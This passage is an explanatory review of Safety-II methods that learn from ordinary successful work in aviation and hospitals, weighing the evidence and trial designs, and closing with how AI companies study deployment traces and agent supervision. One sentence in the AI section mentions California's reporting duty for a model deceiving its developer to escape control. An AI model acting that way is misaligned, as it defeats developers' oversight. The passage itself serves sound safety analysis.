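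The Foundation's *Pressures, Adaptations and Manifestations Framework* (2022) is meant to connect such adaptations with risks and hazards. This is more promising than looking only for successes, because the analyst can ask how near the crew came to a limit. The framework itself provides no data, so an airline still has to gather and combine information from audits, recordings and interviews.

### How often pilots' interventions keep flights safe

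Analysts have implicated human error in 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents. In 2016 Uber, which was planning an air taxi service, cited pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want full autonomy as quickly as possible. Holbrook answered with what he calls a thought experiment. He combined three figures:

- Jets worldwide made 244 million departures between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents.
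- Human error played a part in 80 percent of accidents, which gives 310.
- Pilots handle an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights, according to a 2013 report by a government and industry working group.

| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Human error (accidents) or pilots' handling of a malfunction (other flights) | 310 | 48,799,922 |
| Neither | 78 | 195,199,690 |

Pilots intervened to keep flights safe about 157,000 times for each human error that contributed to an accident (48,799,922 divided by 310), according to a NASA team in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of the American pilots' union, ALPA.

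Some of Holbrook's choices make the figure too low. He used the top of the range for human error, and using 70 percent instead would have given about 180,000. He also counted a flight with three malfunctions only once, and left out bad weather and traffic conflicts.

The larger problems make the calculation overstate how many accidents pilots prevent. It includes interventions that may not have mattered, since a crew that resets a faulty sensor has handled a malfunction but has probably not prevented a crash. Nobody has measured what share of malfunctions would have caused an accident without the pilots. If it was one in 1,000, pilots prevented about 48,800 accidents and contributed to 310, a ratio of 157 to 1. If it was one in 100,000, the ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1.

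The comparison is also uneven because Holbrook counted pilots' interventions on all flights but their errors only on flights that ended in accidents, although line audits find errors on ordinary flights too. For a fairer comparison, researchers would count errors and recoveries on the same flights and determine which malfunctions pilots had caused or made worse.

The estimate is still a good reply to Uber's argument, because nobody can infer from a list of accidents what would happen without pilots. The estimate does not show that automation would do worse, since designers would build it to handle some of the same malfunctions. ALPA used the figure in the same magazine article that set out its campaign against flying airliners with fewer than two pilots. BALPA, its British counterpart, supports both that campaign and the Foundation's programme.

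In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a report for the US aviation regulator, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) concluded that researchers still need data on how crews adapt in daily operations.

### How hospitals collect good cases

Most work on a ward is not recorded automatically the way a flight is, so hospitals depend on what staff notice and report. Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare*, reviewed 22 articles and found 16 tools. Few of the studies measured patient outcomes.

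| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Excellence | A colleague's report of good practice | Thanks to the person, a bulletin, sometimes an interview | Staff report what is striking and overlook what is routine |
| Success debriefing | A team's discussion after a case | Things to repeat, and someone to follow them up | A good result can make a poor decision look sound |
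| Success cause analysis | One case with a good outcome | A list of factors that contributed | The same factors may be present when cases go badly |
| Safety huddle | Brief answers to a few open questions | Notes and a regular summary | Busy staff give vague answers |
| Questionnaire for anaesthesia residents | A trainee's account of one case | Narratives with standard categories | The trainee chooses the case and relies on memory |

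Learning from Excellence is the most studied of these. In the original version, from a British children's intensive care unit, anyone could report a colleague's good practice on an online form. A small team from several professions discussed each report with its author and the person it described, then shared the lessons in a weekly bulletin. A surgical ward asked reporters whom they wished to nominate, what that person did, and how others could learn from it. A French group chose at least one report every three months to examine closely, and found even this time-consuming.

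TALK, a British debriefing tool, is named after its four steps. The team chooses a target for discussion, analyses what helped or hindered, states what it learned, and agrees on key actions and who will do them. An American tool called "Debrief it all" supplies phrases for asking about good and bad parts of the same event. Asking about both is sensible, because a team that debriefs only its successes will seldom discuss the mistakes it recovered from.

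Success cause analysis, which New York Health and Hospitals pioneered, applies the methods of root-cause analysis to good outcomes. Venkatesan and colleagues describe it as a way to understand favourable as well as adverse cases. On the antibiotic ward, analysts might examine a first dose that started on time on a busy evening and find that a nurse had telephoned the pharmacy. But a success, like a failure, has no single root cause, and nurses may telephone just as often on evenings when the dose is late. The analysts would need to compare several on-time doses with several late ones before recommending the call.

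Huddles are shorter. On a Swedish ward for newborn babies, for example, staff met for five to ten minutes in the afternoon, and someone asked what they had succeeded at that day and how they had managed it. When the organisers sorted the answers by Hollnagel's four abilities, many concerned responding and learning, fewer concerned anticipating, and only one concerned monitoring. Staff may not think of watching a stable baby as a success. Hollnagel's own version adds the useful question of what happens when people make the same adjustment under different conditions. The group also colours each day on a calendar to show how far it got, from no discussion to a lesson learned.

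In the questionnaire for anaesthesia residents (doctors training in the specialty), each resident picks a case that required adaptation, describes it in detail, and ticks boxes for what went right, the difficulties, the resources used and the area of practice. The boxes let a department compare many cases while keeping the detailed accounts. But residents will probably choose an emergency over a quiet operating list that went smoothly because of an early phone call.

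### Choosing among millions of ordinary cases

A random sample of ordinary cases gives unbiased rates, but observers spend most of their time on flights or patients that present little difficulty. Suppose an airline makes 100,000 flights a year, of which 2,000 meet storms near their destination, and can observe 400. A random sample would include about eight stormy flights. It would be better to observe 200 stormy flights, chosen using forecasts, and 200 others.

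The airline must then correct for the choice. If crews change their plan on 60 percent of the stormy flights and 10 percent of the others, observers will see it on 140 of 400 flights, or 35 percent. The true rate for the whole airline is

(2,000 × 0.60 + 98,000 × 0.10) / 100,000 = 11 percent

NASA's speed study has the same limitation. The researchers chose its 1,000 flights so that half had been too fast, which let them study what comes before excess speed but not how common it is.

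Well-designed interviews can still produce data that are hard to analyse. NASA planned to interview many kinds of aviation workers to produce statistically reliable estimates of risks and trends. In *Aviation Safety* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged the design appropriate but found that sampling and other problems complicated the analysis.

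A small unit may not need to sample cases. A Dutch surgical team changed its regular meeting to review the whole course of its patients' treatment, including good results that followed poor care. The team set aside 20 minutes for inpatients and 10 for severe adverse events, so that complications no longer took up the time needed to discuss other patients.

Organisations also need to consider failures. In a NASA report, Holbrook and colleagues argue for studying the missing data on safe flights, using the example of Abraham Wald, a statistician who studied bullet holes in Allied aircraft during the Second World War. Wald advised putting armour where the returning aircraft had no holes, since aircraft hit there had not come back. But the returning aircraft were the successes, and anyone who had studied only them, without considering the lost ones, would have armoured the wrong places.

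Every sample should include some randomly chosen cases, because observers who choose only conditions they already consider difficult will not find other difficult conditions. The rest can come from conditions linked to known hazards, such as first doses during a handover.

### Typical work and exceptional performers

Safety-II is mainly about how ordinary staff succeed with ordinary resources. Positive deviance is an older approach that involves finding people or units that do exceptionally well and trying to spread what they do. Birkeli and colleagues treat the two as related but separate, and the difference affects what a study can show. Watching typical nurses on the antibiotic ward would show that they are all busy with handover, while watching the ward with the best record might show only that it has more nurses.

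The labels overlap in practice. An Italian study that used the name Learning from Excellence compared 42 units on a shared regional scoring system and identified the best seven, which is closer to positive deviance. The report by Sarter and colleagues examined 14 accidents in which crews prevented a worse outcome. Such rescues show what skilled pilots can do, but not how they usually work.

Some exceptional records are due to luck. If 42 hospitals each treat 200 patients and every hospital has the same 5 percent risk of a complication, the average hospital will have ten complications, but the best will typically have about four. Researchers who visited the best hospital would find good practices there, as they would in most hospitals, so they should first check that it does well year after year with similar patients, and then look for practices that the average hospitals lack.

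### How observation changes the work

People tend to follow rules more closely when they know they are being watched. A pilot who normally makes a check during a turn may wait until the aircraft is flying straight, so the observer will underestimate the gap between practice and procedure. The protections in line audits reduce this effect by removing the fear of punishment, though a pilot may still want to impress a colleague.

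An airline could measure how much an observer's presence changes the way crews fly. It has recordings of flights with and without an observer, so it can compare how closely the crews kept to approach speeds on similar routes. If the observed crews flew noticeably better, the audit has underestimated the errors. Hospitals could make a similar comparison using times in the electronic record.

Recorders affect pilots' behavior less because they run on every flight, but pilots may respond to the limits the airline sets. If the airline checks for excess speed only at 1,000 feet, a pilot can slow down just before that height and avoid being counted without flying a better approach. Removing identifying details protects people but can make the data less useful. The American system for sharing aviation safety data removes the airline and the time of flight, and Holbrook and colleagues point out that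 researchers then cannot reliably match its records with other sources. An airline could instead let a small trusted group keep the key that links records to crews, and contact a crew only to ask what it was doing.

### Keeping praise useful

A nurse on the antibiotic ward might nominate a colleague who "went above and beyond" to get a late dose started. This would please the colleague, but nobody else could act on the report. In a useful report, the nurse would explain that the bag had missed the porter's round, so her colleague telephoned the pharmacy and collected it herself while another nurse watched her patients. The ward could then send porters at once for first doses, rather than just giving her a certificate for making up for a fault in the timetable.

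Some Learning from Excellence reports lead to an interview of 10 to 15 minutes to get more detail and gather ideas for improvement. In one intensive care unit, staff received positive reports for prescribing antibiotics to a standard set beforehand, or for giving new antibiotics promptly. Each report explained what they had achieved and why it mattered. These criteria base the praise on something other than popularity, but they cover only practices that somebody has already identified as good.

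A good outcome does not make an action worth copying either. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of abandoning a take-off, which is sometimes the safest choice and sometimes more dangerous than continuing. They want analysts to separate behaviour that is desirable in itself from behaviour that merely came before a good result. For the nurse who fetched the bag, the reviewers should therefore ask what she knew when she left the ward, what could have happened to her other patients, and whether they would want her to do it again on a night when nobody could cover for her.

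## Whether Safety-II interventions improve safety

Few studies of Safety-II tools have compared harm with and without the tool, and most report only what staff thought of it. The comparison is needed because a ward can collect excellence reports, follow them up carefully and still harm as many patients as before.

### What researchers have measured

In February 2023, Birkeli and colleagues searched eight databases for tools of this kind in health care. They found 5,298 records, read 126 articles in full and kept 22. Five of these only propose a tool. The other 17 report data, and nine of them come from the UK, three from the US, and one each from France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden. None comes from primary care.

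The review leaves out FRAM, positive deviance and appreciative inquiry (asking people when their organisation is at its best and building on the answers) because other reviews had covered them. Leaving out FRAM probably excluded little evidence about harm, since Verhagen and colleagues found that researchers who use it struggle to show any improvement. The search also ended before the English evaluation of systems-based investigations, but that study counted recommendations, not injured patients.

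Most of the 17 studies relied on surveys and interviews. In the British unit that invented Learning from Excellence, 93 percent of staff respondents agreed that it can improve morale, and 87 percent that it can improve care. In the French unit, 88 percent agreed that stress in emergencies had decreased, although none of the changes was statistically significant. Morale matters for keeping nurses, but liking the program does not put them in a good position to judge whether infections have become rarer.

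Birkeli and colleagues name three studies with objective measures. A Japanese team analysed the text of incident reports and found that 88 percent described incidents with no substantial effect on the patient. This describes what staff report, so it can't show that any method made patients safer. The other two studies found reductions in antibiotic use and in cardiac arrests, and Birkeli and colleagues rate both as high quality. But their rating tool applies different criteria to each type of study design, so a study can score well without a control group.

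### Fewer antibiotics and fewer cardiac arrests

The antibiotic study took place in the 31-bed children's intensive care unit in Birmingham where Learning from Excellence began. *Impact of Positive Feedback on Antimicrobial Stewardship* (Jones, Isaac and colleagues, 2019) describes how a project team filed 554 excellence reports for good prescribing and prompt treatment between July and December 2017 and held 76 follow-up interviews. The study compared antibiotic use with the same months of 2016 because the mix of patients changes with the seasons.

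Antibiotic use fell from 2.15 to 2.01 doses per bed per day, or 6.5 percent. Use of meropenem, an antibiotic that works against many kinds of bacteria, fell by 17.6 percent. The rate of infections children caught in hospital did not change significantly, so the reductions do not seem to have done harm.

The study had no control unit. The NHS already required hospitals to reduce antibiotic use every year, so some fall was likely without any excellence reports, and a comparison of two half-years can't show whether use was already falling. The patients may also have differed in ways the team did not measure. The meropenem result is harder to attribute to other causes, because the hospital was restricting a similar antibiotic at the time, and Jones and colleagues had expected this to increase meropenem use if it had any effect.

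The results inside the unit only partly fit the theory. The share of prescriptions that met the team's standard rose from 46 to 73 percent, as expected if praise works. The team also praised prompt treatment, but the share of new antibiotics that children received within an hour stayed at about 79 percent. Staff recorded the time of the decision to treat in only 47 percent of cases, and this did not improve either. Written daily reviews of whether a child still needed the drug rose from 36 to 66 percent, although the excellence reports did not target these reviews.

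Jones and colleagues suggest that praise had more effect on prescribing because only about 30 people prescribe, so each received more of it, whereas about 300 share the job of recording times. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results. They add that people may have changed their behaviour because somebody was checking several beds every day. Since daily reviews improved by 30 percentage points without being a target, general attention to antibiotics probably explains some of the other gains too.

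The cardiac arrest study reports a much larger change. McGregor (2017) and two colleagues worked in an acute medical unit in Lanarkshire, Scotland. Between October 2014 and February 2016 the unit had 4.3 cardiac arrests per 1,000 deaths and live discharges. From March to December 2016 it had 1.1. (The table in the review by Birkeli and colleagues gives the earlier rate as 4.3 per 100, which is a misprint.)

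The part of the project that came from Safety-II was "Save of the Month". Staff chose a patient whose care had gone very well, displayed the anonymous story in the staff room, and discussed it as a team. Later they also asked why the care had worked and how to make that happen more reliably. This was one of five parts. The team also introduced:

- fixed times for checking vital signs, with boards outside each room showing when the next check was due
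- a single place to write each patient's target oxygen level, on the chart that support workers actually read
- a checklist for responding to low oxygen
- a daily briefing that began with the sickest patients

Hollnagel would class most of these as Safety-I. The team chose to focus on low oxygen after searching case notes for signs of deterioration that staff had missed, which is also a conventional method. McGregor reports that some ideas for changes came from Save of the Month but gives no data on its effect, so its contribution to the fall is unknown.

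According to ihub's *Reducing cardiac arrests for people at risk of deterioration in hospital care*, there were on average 17 fewer cardiac arrests a month across 16 Scottish hospitals between March 2013 and March 2019. NHSScotland puts the national fall in the cardiac arrest rate at 28 percent. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

McGregor's figures allow a rough check on this. The unit accounted for 26 percent of the hospital's arrests before March 2016 and 11 percent afterwards. For every 100 arrests elsewhere in the hospital, the unit therefore had 35 before (26 / 74) and 12 after (11 / 89), a fall of about 65 percent relative to the other wards. The unit's own rate fell by 74 percent. If patient numbers stayed steady, these two falls imply that arrests in the rest of the hospital fell by about 27 percent, which is close to the national figure. The national trend therefore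 explains part of the improvement, but most of it was specific to the unit.

Chance could also explain the drop in arrests, because the health service chose the unit for its high rate, and extreme rates tend to move back towards the average. But the rate stayed high from the project's start in July 2014 until February 2016, which makes chance less likely. The timing also makes it harder to credit the project with the drop, because most of the project fell within the "baseline" period, and staff had achieved a run of perfect scores for vital-sign checks by October 2015, five months before arrests dropped. The benefit may have taken time to appear, or something else may have changed in March 2016.

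*Reducing cardiac arrests in the acute admissions unit*, by Beckett, Inglis and colleagues, describes a project at Stirling Royal Infirmary in a similar unit that had more arrests in 2010 than any other ward in the hospital. Like McGregor's team, the Stirling team introduced a structured response to deteriorating patients. It also improved decisions about care at the end of life, but it learned from adverse events rather than saves. The two Scottish units reported progress after studying opposite kinds of case, so the improvement may have come from the structured response.

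Cardiac arrest research also gives reason to distrust comparisons of a hospital with its own past. Buist, Harrison and colleagues (2007) note in *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* that several such single-hospital studies had found fewer arrests, but the only randomised study of medical emergency teams had not. Early gains can also fade. *Shifting the Paradigm* reports that arrests in an American intensive care unit for children with heart disease fell below the usual rate for several months after staff began using a bedside tool for high-risk patients, but the improvement did not last. McGregor's figures cover only ten months after the drop.

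### A ward where attitudes stayed the same

*Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles* (Wahl, Stenmarker and Ros, 2022) followed the Swedish newborn ward whose staff met to discuss what they had done well that day. Hollnagel attended one of the early huddles and advised the ward, so critics can't easily dismiss the result as a misunderstanding of his ideas.

The researchers sent the ward's staff, about 70 people, the same questionnaire on safety culture four times between October 2018 and December 2020. Each time, 44 to 59 percent replied. Their answers to the eleven statements hardly changed, except that "I point out when I think something is about to go wrong" scored significantly lower in December 2020 than in October 2019. This drop may be due to chance, because with eleven independent statements and a 5 percent threshold, there is a 43 percent chance of at least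 one false alarm (1 − 0.95^11) even if nothing has changed.

The lack of change is also weak evidence against the huddles. The median answers were already 4 or 5 out of 5 on almost every statement, which left little room to improve. The ward planned daily huddles but cut them to twice a week and did not hold all of those. It had one manager instead of two for a time, and the last survey came during the COVID-19 pandemic. There was no comparison ward to show whether scores would have fallen without the huddles.

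Wahl and colleagues also interviewed 14 staff. Most were positive about the huddles, but they found it hard to describe things that had gone well. Birkeli and colleagues conclude from this study that the method was not feasible. That seems too harsh, because the ward was still using it after two years and had made practical improvements as a result.

### What a control group adds

A randomised trial of a related idea shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. Lawton, O'Hara and colleagues (2017), in *Can patient involvement improve patient safety?*, tested a programme called Patient Reporting and Action for a Safe Environment (PRASE). In practice, PRASE resembles a Safety-II method because it collects information about ordinary care, including good experiences, and leaves each ward's staff to decide what to change. But its questionnaire draws on James Reason's model of accidents,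 so it is not itself a Safety-II method.

The researchers randomly assigned 33 wards in five hospitals, 17 to use PRASE and 16 to carry on as usual. On the PRASE wards, patients answered 44 questions about topics such as communication and teamwork, and could report specific incidents. Staff then met to discuss the answers and plan improvements, and repeated the process later in the year. The researchers measured the patients' scores and the share of patients who, on a set day each month, had none of four harms: pressure ulcers, falls, blood clots, and urinary infections from catheters.

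PRASE had no significant effect on any outcome after six or twelve months. At twelve months the difference in harm-free care was 0.03 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.6 points worse to 3.5 points better. The table shows the share of patients who had at least one of the four harms.

| | Before | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRASE wards | 8.6% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
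| Control wards | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.5% |

After six months, harm had fallen by 30 percent on the PRASE wards, but it had also fallen by 22 percent on the control wards. By the end of the year, most of the improvement had disappeared from both. A six-month study of the PRASE wards alone would have shown only the 30 percent fall. Jones and McGregor had no control wards that could have revealed a pattern like this.

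The trial did not rule out that PRASE reduces harm. Harm was just under 8 percent and the interval extended 3.5 points either way, so the programme could have nearly halved harm or increased it by nearly half. Many wards also carried out little of the programme. Only 4 of the 17 completed at least three quarters of its steps, only three planning teams included a doctor, and nine meetings had just two people. When Lawton and colleagues allowed for this, the estimated benefit for harms that arose on the ward itself rose to 5.4 percentage points, but the interval ran from 3.9 points worse to 14.6 better.

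Wards struggled to make even apparently easy changes when those changes required help from the pharmacy or the buildings department. Learning Teams and huddles are likely to have the same difficulty.

Research on the wider "systems approach" to health care has the same weakness as the Safety-II studies. In *Systems approach to health service design, delivery and improvement*, Komashie, Ward and colleagues reviewed 35 studies that compared such an approach with usual care. Nearly all found benefits, and on average the odds of a bad outcome for patients were about half as high. But 28 of the 35 only compared results before and after a change, and the two studies that found no benefit both had concurrent control groups.

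The average also combines very different studies. About 91 percent of the variation between the results for patients reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so a particular hospital shouldn't expect to halve its odds. The approaches included Lean, a method for removing waste that began in car manufacturing, and repeated cycles of small tests, so supporters of Safety-II can't credit these results to Safety-II.

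Komashie and colleagues included two randomised trials, and both found clear improvements. In one, researchers in Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Mozambique worked with 36 health facilities to get HIV drugs to more women and screen more of their babies. In the other, researchers helped general practices identify smokers and refer them for support. Both teams knew in advance what they wanted to improve, whereas the PRASE team could not predict whether a ward would choose to work on noise at night or on staff roles.

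### The critics, and the evidence for older methods

*The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020), which is mainly about workplace injuries, groups Safety-II with Safety Differently and Human and Organizational Performance as the "New View". It calls their main claims "a collection of untested propositions". Cooper found no peer-reviewed evidence that these approaches reduce incidents or injuries. Regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand had still taken up the ideas, which he attributes to faith in the scholars who proposed them.

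Cooper also argues that these approaches have no practical methods for improving safety, so their advocates fall back on Safety-I when they have an actual problem to solve. McGregor's project supports him, since its checklists and fixed times were conventional. He also objects that Hollnagel often changes his definition of Safety-II, and that advocates of Human and Organizational Performance describe it as neither a process nor a program. Both make the ideas difficult to test, because a study can't show that Safety-II fails unless some particular activity counts as Safety-II.

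His claim that there was no evidence is slightly too strong, because the antibiotic and cardiac arrest studies were already in print, though neither was strong or concerned injuries to workers. His main point still holds six years later for injuries at work. The evidence for health care has grown since then, but mostly through more staff surveys.

Verhagen and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Safety-II, make a similar complaint. They think its advocates have seldom developed, tested and evaluated interventions, and should state in advance how each is supposed to work so that others can check. Part of the difficulty, they say, is deciding what to measure, because judging Safety-II by Safety-I measures such as adverse events seems paradoxical. They suggest assessing abilities like learning and responding instead, perhaps with the kind of portfolio that trainees use to document their skills.

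If more operations go as needed and intended, fewer patients are injured in them. A successful Safety-II programme should therefore reduce adverse events even if its staff never discuss them, so the paradox is only apparent. A portfolio could show that a hospital had become better at discussing its work, which is worth knowing, but patients might be no safer.

Verhagen and colleagues also suggest that some well-known patient safety successes may have worked for Safety-II reasons. The surgical safety checklist may help by making surgical teams discuss risks and resources before they start, rather than by enforcing compliance. A Michigan project to reduce infections from catheters also used a checklist, but hospitals had to adapt it and redesign their daily routines to fit. These are good hypotheses but not evidence for Safety-II, because people can reinterpret almost any success after the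 event. Researchers could test them by giving two groups of hospitals the same checklist, then auditing compliance in one group and helping teams adapt the checklist in the other.

Defenders of Safety-II can reply that root-cause analysis has not been shown to improve safety either. Birkeli and colleagues cite research suggesting that most incident reporting systems do not lead to learning or make patients safer. The rate of harm to patients also seems to have stopped falling, although hospitals have investigated incidents for two decades. In the Never Events reports that Anderson and Watt reviewed, just under half of the 144 mismatches between demand and capacity led to no action.

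This is a fair reply, but it does not measure what root-cause analysis achieves. A stable harm rate does not show that investigations fail, because the rate might have risen without them as hospitals treated older and sicker patients. Inferring failure from a stable rate has the same flaw as McGregor's comparison.

The reply also applies only to investigation. Prevention has better evidence. Studies of the surgical checklist found fewer deaths, and studies of the Michigan project found fewer infections. These were also before-and-after studies, but they were large and measured harm directly. A hospital choosing between a proven checklist and a Safety-II huddle should take the checklist. A hospital choosing between a poor root-cause analysis and a Learning Team has little outcome evidence for either, and can reasonably consider the cost, the quality of the proposed actions and what families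 need to know.

### Why proof is hard

Serious harms are rare, so researchers need a great many cases to detect a change in them. Suppose a procedure harms 1.0 patients per 1,000 and a new method reduces this to 0.8, a fall of one fifth. The usual formula for the number of cases needed in each arm of a trial is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm without and with the method. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (its "power"). With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.0008, n is about 353,000. The first row below shows this case, and the other rows use the same formula.

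| What researchers count | Without the method | With the method | Cases in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare harm | 1.0 per 1,000 | 0.8 per 1,000 | 353,000 |
| Any harm to a hospital patient | 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| First antibiotic doses that start late | 20% | 10% | 200 |

These numbers assume that every case is independent. Patients on one ward share nurses and routines, so their results tend to be alike, and each extra patient adds less information. Researchers who randomise whole wards therefore multiply the required number of patients by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per ward and the ICC, or intraclass correlation coefficient, measures how alike they are. Lawton and colleagues assumed 25 patients per ward and an ICC of 0.05, which gives a multiplier of 2.2. They wanted to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in patients' scores, which takes about 174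 independent patients in each arm, or 384 after the multiplier, and therefore 16 wards.

For the rare harm, even a tiny ICC matters because the groups are large. If each hospital contributes 10,000 cases and the ICC is 0.0001, the multiplier is 2. The trial then needs about 706,000 cases, or 71 hospitals, in each arm.

A single hospital is unlikely to get a reliable answer by comparing two years of its own figures. With 40,000 cases a year, it would expect 40 of these harms, or about 32 if the new method worked as supposed. But the number varies by chance, and a hospital that changed nothing would record at least eight fewer harms in the second year about one time in five.

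The second row of the table is more encouraging. If up to 10 percent of hospital patients suffer some harm, a trial that counted all harms would need thousands of patients, not hundreds of thousands, though clustering would increase the number. Researchers would have to identify harms from patients' records rather than from incident reports, because a method that makes staff more open may increase reports while harm is falling.

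### What a convincing trial would look like

Researchers could start by measuring something that happens before harm and much more often. In the syringe example, a colleague's check stops 99 of every 100 wrong syringes from reaching a patient. A trial would need about 3.5 million doses in each arm to show that wrong doses had fallen by a fifth, from 1.0 to 0.8 per 10,000, but only about 35,000 to show that wrong syringes had fallen by a fifth. The smaller trial is informative only if the colleague's check stays as good as it was, so researchers would have to monitor that too. If the nurses made fewer errors but their colleagues began to trust them and check less carefully, patients could be in more danger than before.

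About 200 first antibiotic doses in each arm would be enough to detect a halving in the number given late, if the doses were independent. With 25 doses per ward and the same ICC as in PRASE, that becomes about 430 doses, or 18 wards in each arm. So a trial about the size of PRASE could test whether Learning Teams have that effect. Separate medical research would have to show how much a late dose affects patients.

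Choosing a measure is harder when staff decide what to improve, which is the point of most Safety-II methods. Each ward could name two problems before the trial begins, such as late antibiotics and mislabelled blood samples. Researchers would then toss a coin to decide which one the ward's Learning Team takes up first, and measure both. Staff may behave better just because their work is being measured, but that should shrink both problems by similar amounts, so a larger drop in the chosen problem would suggest that the team's work helped. The ward would have to pick problems where fixing one is unlikely to affect the other, since fixing a shortage of nurses, for example, might reduce both.

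Many hospitals would object to withholding a method they believe in, but they could use a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward adopts the method, a few wards at a time and in random order. Wards that have not started yet serve as controls for those that have. This design would have helped separate the effect of Save of the Month from the national fall in cardiac arrests, provided that the wards had introduced it separately from the checklists.

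Comparing a Safety-II method only with usual practice would not answer Cooper's objection, because any ward that receives a facilitator, regular meetings and a manager's attention may improve. Another group of wards should therefore get the same time and support for a well-run conventional method, such as root-cause analysis with strong actions. Researchers should also record how many meetings took place, who attended, and which changes each ward made. The PRASE team knew that most of their wards had received only part of the programme because they kept such records. Researchers should follow the wards for at least a year, since harm had fallen at six months but later rose again.

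## Learning from the normal operation of deployed AI systems

Researchers who study ordinary work in a hospital have to send observers to the wards. Companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, already have much of the equivalent evidence, because every message passes through their servers and gives them a daily record of ordinary use. Public reporting on AI safety is nevertheless mostly about failures.

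### What databases and laws collect

The AI Incident Database, a public archive compiled largely from news reports, lists cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. It helps designers learn what has gone wrong. But an error appears there only if somebody notices and reports it, and nobody can work out a failure rate from the archive because it doesn't count the uses that went well.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority that can act. Most incidents the law defines involve injury or death. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, which must be reported even if nobody has been hurt. This applies only if the deception happens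 outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law therefore covers at least one hazard as well as losses.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are not yet in effect. One of these will require providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life. This is closer to a duty to study normal operation than anything Hollnagel found in health care, though a provider might try to meet it with a log of complaints.

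### What a deployment trace contains

A deployment trace is the record of what an AI system and its users did in real use. Suppose an accountant asks an AI agent (a system that can use tools as well as write) to match a month's invoices to payments. The trace would include her request, the files the agent opened, her message that one supplier bills in euros, and her refusal to let the agent email a customer. Nobody would file a report because the job ended well, but a safety analyst would want to know about the last two events.

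| Part of the trace | What an analyst can learn | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled conversations | Which tasks people bring and how the system handles them | The record stops when the user closes the window. |
| Corrections | Errors that users noticed | An error nobody noticed looks like a success. |
| Interruptions | When users stepped in | Some users stop the system because they already have what they need. |
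| Approvals and refusals | Which actions users accept | Some users approve without reading. |
| Workarounds | Weaknesses that users meet again and again | An old workaround looks like an ordinary instruction. |

Workarounds are probably the least studied of these. People who use AI systems every day learn to start a new conversation when the old one becomes muddled, have a second model check the first, or keep a file of standing instructions such as "never edit the tax table". Each instruction probably records something that once went wrong. Most of these adaptations are what transfusion researchers call forced, because users cannot repair the model themselves.

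### Analysing conversations in bulk

Nobody could read all these traces, and many of them contain private information. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to deal with both problems (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as the topic and the user's request, leaving out private details. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions, and another model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any summary that still contains private information. Analysts then explore a map of the groups.

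The team tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations that it had generated on known topics. Clio recovered the right categories with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Real conversations are probably less tidy. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about 49 dollars, so a company could afford one every day.

Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam. Anthropic also compared its automatic filters for harmful content with a second model's assessment of the same conversations. The two mostly agreed (the correlation across groups was 0.71). Where they differed, the filters had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players describing monsters, and had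 missed translations of sexually explicit text. An incident database would be unlikely to include the false alarms, because they involved no accident.

For this safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Outsiders therefore see less detailed results than the company's own investigators do.

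OpenAI's equivalent is an economic study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing account for nearly 80 percent of conversations. The HBS AI Institute describes a sample of about 1.1 million, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* mentions 1.5 million conversations. No researcher saw the messages. According to Deming, a co-author, a model sorted them by features including topic, purpose and how satisfied the user seemed. Programming was a small share of ChatGPT use but one of the main uses in Anthropic's sample, so an operator can't assume that its users resemble another company's.

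Both studies describe what people ask for much better than whether they got it. A satisfied user may have received a wrong answer, and neither company can see what happens when the user later relies on it.

Outside researchers have begun to get access. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a spring 2026 pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies using Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each group had a sample of about 250,000 conversations, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. Anthropic still runs the tool and holds the data.

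### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the closest thing so far to a line audit of AI agents. It covers whole sessions of Claude Code, an agent for programmers, and 998,481 individual actions by agents that other businesses built on Claude.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

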